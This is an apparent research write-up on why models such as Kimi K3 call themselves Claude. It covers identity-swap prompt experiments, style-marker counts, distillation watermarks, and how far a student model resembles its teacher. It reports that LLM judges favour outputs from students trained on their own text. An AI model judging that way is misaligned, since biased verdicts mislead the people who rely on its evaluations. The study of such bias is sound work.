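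Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, ran a separate study with other models as controls. Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 7 of 48 answers, while a Qwen model and a GPT model never did so in 48 answers each. If the answers were independent, two models equally prone to this error would differ this much only about 1% of the time. But most of Kimi's Claude claims came from one wording of the question, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent errors would be.

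The controls show that exposure to recent web text doesn't make every model call itself Claude, but they can't establish that distillation caused the difference, because Qwen may have had more training on its own name. In the experiment with names removed, two Qwen 3.5 base models often identified themselves as Qwen before any post-training, which suggests that Alibaba had put Qwen's name into the pretraining text.

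Greenblatt also wrote the start of Kimi's reply and let the model finish it. Kimi then produced dated version labels such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Claude models don't call themselves by these labels, so Kimi probably didn't learn them from Claude's ordinary answers. Some commentators think Moonshot trained on records of requests to Claude, which would contain the labels. But programmers also put the labels in public code, and Kimi K3's training text reportedly runs to early 2026, so Kimi could have learned them from the web.

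Other evidence weighs against Claude as the source. When Kimi's written reasoning mentioned a creator it should avoid claiming, that creator was OpenAI three times as often as Anthropic. One possible reason is that developers have known since 2023 that their models may call themselves ChatGPT, and have trained them not to. A model that has learned to avoid one famous name may give the next most familiar one instead. Greenblatt found that Kimi described its values much as Claude does, but that its reasoning style was closer to that of OpenAI's models.

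### Telling a model that it is Claude

The identity-swap experiment tested whether a model had learned a whole character along with the name. The researchers gave seven models a one-line instruction such as "You are Claude" and compared their behavior with and without it. If a model had learned to write as Claude but normally wrote as itself, the instruction should switch it to Claude's style, whereas a model that had learned only the name should keep its usual style.

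Most models accepted most of the names suggested to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed that it was Kimi in all ten runs. Kimi K3 had called itself Claude without prompting, but it accepted that name in only five of ten runs.

The researchers compared styles by counting how often certain markers appeared in each model's answers, such as an opening like "I want to be direct with you". The table gives the share of answers containing each marker.

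| Model | "… with you" opening | "genuinely" | "I appreciate" | A long dash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 92% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 92% |
| GLM 5.2, no name given | 12% | 28% | 11% | 54% |
| GLM 5.2, told it is Claude | 42% | 69% | 61% | 93% |
| Kimi K3, no name given | 11% | 56% | 21% | 95% |
| Kimi K3, told it is Claude | 11% | 48% | 23% | 92% |

GLM 5.2, from Zhipu, changed a great deal. It used two phrases typical of Claude more often, but it also began saying "I appreciate" in 61% of its answers, which Claude almost never did, and used more long dashes, though Claude used none. This looks like a caricature of Claude, which GLM could have learned from Claude's outputs or from people's descriptions and parodies of them. The style counts don't include a test in which GLM was told it was some other model, so part of the change might come from being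 given any name.

Kimi K3's style hardly changed, even though the table shows that it differed from Claude's on these markers. Kimi used the "with you" opening about an eighth as often as Claude, and it used long dashes as often as GPT-5.2. The researchers suggest that any Claude text in its training blended into a single default character. But Kimi accepted the name only half the time, so the instruction may also have had little effect on it. The researchers picked the markers by hand from one set of test scenarios, and other features of Kimi's writing could be closer to Claude's.

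### What a student keeps of its teacher's style

When researchers know which teacher model a student model learned from, they can measure how much of the teacher's style carried over. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a watermark, a hidden pattern that makes a model slightly more likely to choose certain words in certain contexts. A detector given the pattern can find it, but a reader would notice nothing unusual. Students trained on watermarked text picked up the pattern. The detector flagged 79.2% of texts from students of one teacher and 81.1% from students of another. For students trained on the same teachers' unwatermarked text, the rates were 1.4% and 1.3%.

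Student models also pick up their teachers' natural habits. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) tested ways to identify a student's teacher from a list of candidates. Measuring how similar the student's text was to each candidate's did not work well enough, but recurring grammatical patterns gave a fairly strong signal. The earlier comparison of how often models used nouns and verbs would not detect such patterns.

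A student may also resemble a model for reasons that predate its training on the teacher's text. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses the student's own base model as a reference, so only what changed in training counts as evidence. This requires access to the base model, which outsiders often lack. The paper also warns that most leading models may already have learned from one another, which makes a clean comparison hard to find.

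Teacher models can favor students trained on their outputs, responding to traits the students have kept. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of two base models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the teachers judge pairs of students. When the teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini, each student's win rate with its own teacher judging was on average 24% to 28% above the midpoint of its win rates with the two judges. A student with a midpoint of 50% would therefore win about 62% to 64% of its comparisons when its own teacher judged and 36% to 38% when the other did. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no such bias when paired, so the effect depends on which teachers are compared.

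However, the teachers identified their own students' text at only about chance level, even though a trained classifier could tell the students apart. The students had kept some of their teachers' style, and it affected the teachers' preferences.

### Whether a student would claim its teacher's text

Apparently no one has published an experiment testing whether a distilled model identifies its teacher's text as its own. *Preference Leakage* tested the reverse, but the results may differ because a student has trained on its teacher's writing, while a teacher would not normally have seen its student's.

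Suppose a model's own text has a head start of X = 1 over another model's. The bell-curve formula then gives a pair accuracy of Φ(1/√2), or 76%. If training the first model on the second's outputs removes 80% of the difference in style, X falls to 0.2 and accuracy falls to Φ(0.2/√2), or 56%. An experimenter would need about 30 pairs to have a good chance of distinguishing 76% accuracy from guessing, but about 600 to distinguish 56%.

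Training two students on the same teacher would bring them closer to each other as well. If a student's style is s before training and its teacher's is t, then removing 80% of the gap gives it the style t + 0.2(s − t). For two students that started at s₁ and s₂, the difference that remains is

[t + 0.2(s₁ − t)] − [t + 0.2(s₂ − t)] = 0.2(s₁ − s₂).

The teacher's style cancels out when the students are compared, leaving a fifth of their original difference. Two companies that distilled the same model could therefore produce assistants that mistake each other's text for their own, even if neither company had used the other's outputs.

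The student might even identify its teacher's text as its own more often than the text it wrote itself. Models tend to claim the better text, and developers usually pick a stronger model as the teacher. If the teacher's better writing counts for 0.5 on the same scale, accuracy falls to 42%. The student would also have learned how an assistant writes partly from its teacher, so the teacher's text might match the student's representation of its own style better than the student's own text does.

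GLM-4.5 comes closest to a real example, but it doesn't settle the question. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, it called itself Claude in half its answers and labeled nearly half of all the texts as its own. They suggest that GLM treated itself as Claude, associated Claude with good writing, and so labeled the texts it rated as good as its own.

This is plausible, but it would not mean that GLM recognized Claude's style. Claude and GLM together wrote only 20% of the texts (10% each), so GLM must have claimed many by other models. Bai and colleagues based their explanation on GLM's written reasoning and did not test it, for example by telling GLM its real name to see if it claimed fewer texts. They also doubted that distillation could explain why models attributed so many texts to GPT and Claude, because training on GPT's text would not obviously make a model credit GPT with other models'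 writing. One possible reason, suggested by the experiment with names removed, is that a model can learn to associate a general assistant style with a famous name.

A direct test would train one copy of a base model on Claude's answers with all names removed, another on GPT's, and a third on human answers to the same questions. Each copy would then try to pick out its own text from pairs in which the other text came from Claude or GPT. If distillation causes the confusion, the copy trained on Claude's answers should do worse against Claude than against GPT, and the copy trained on GPT's answers should do the opposite. Giving every copy the same new name, and checking that each one used that name, would show whether the confusion remained when the model no longer called itself Claude or GPT.
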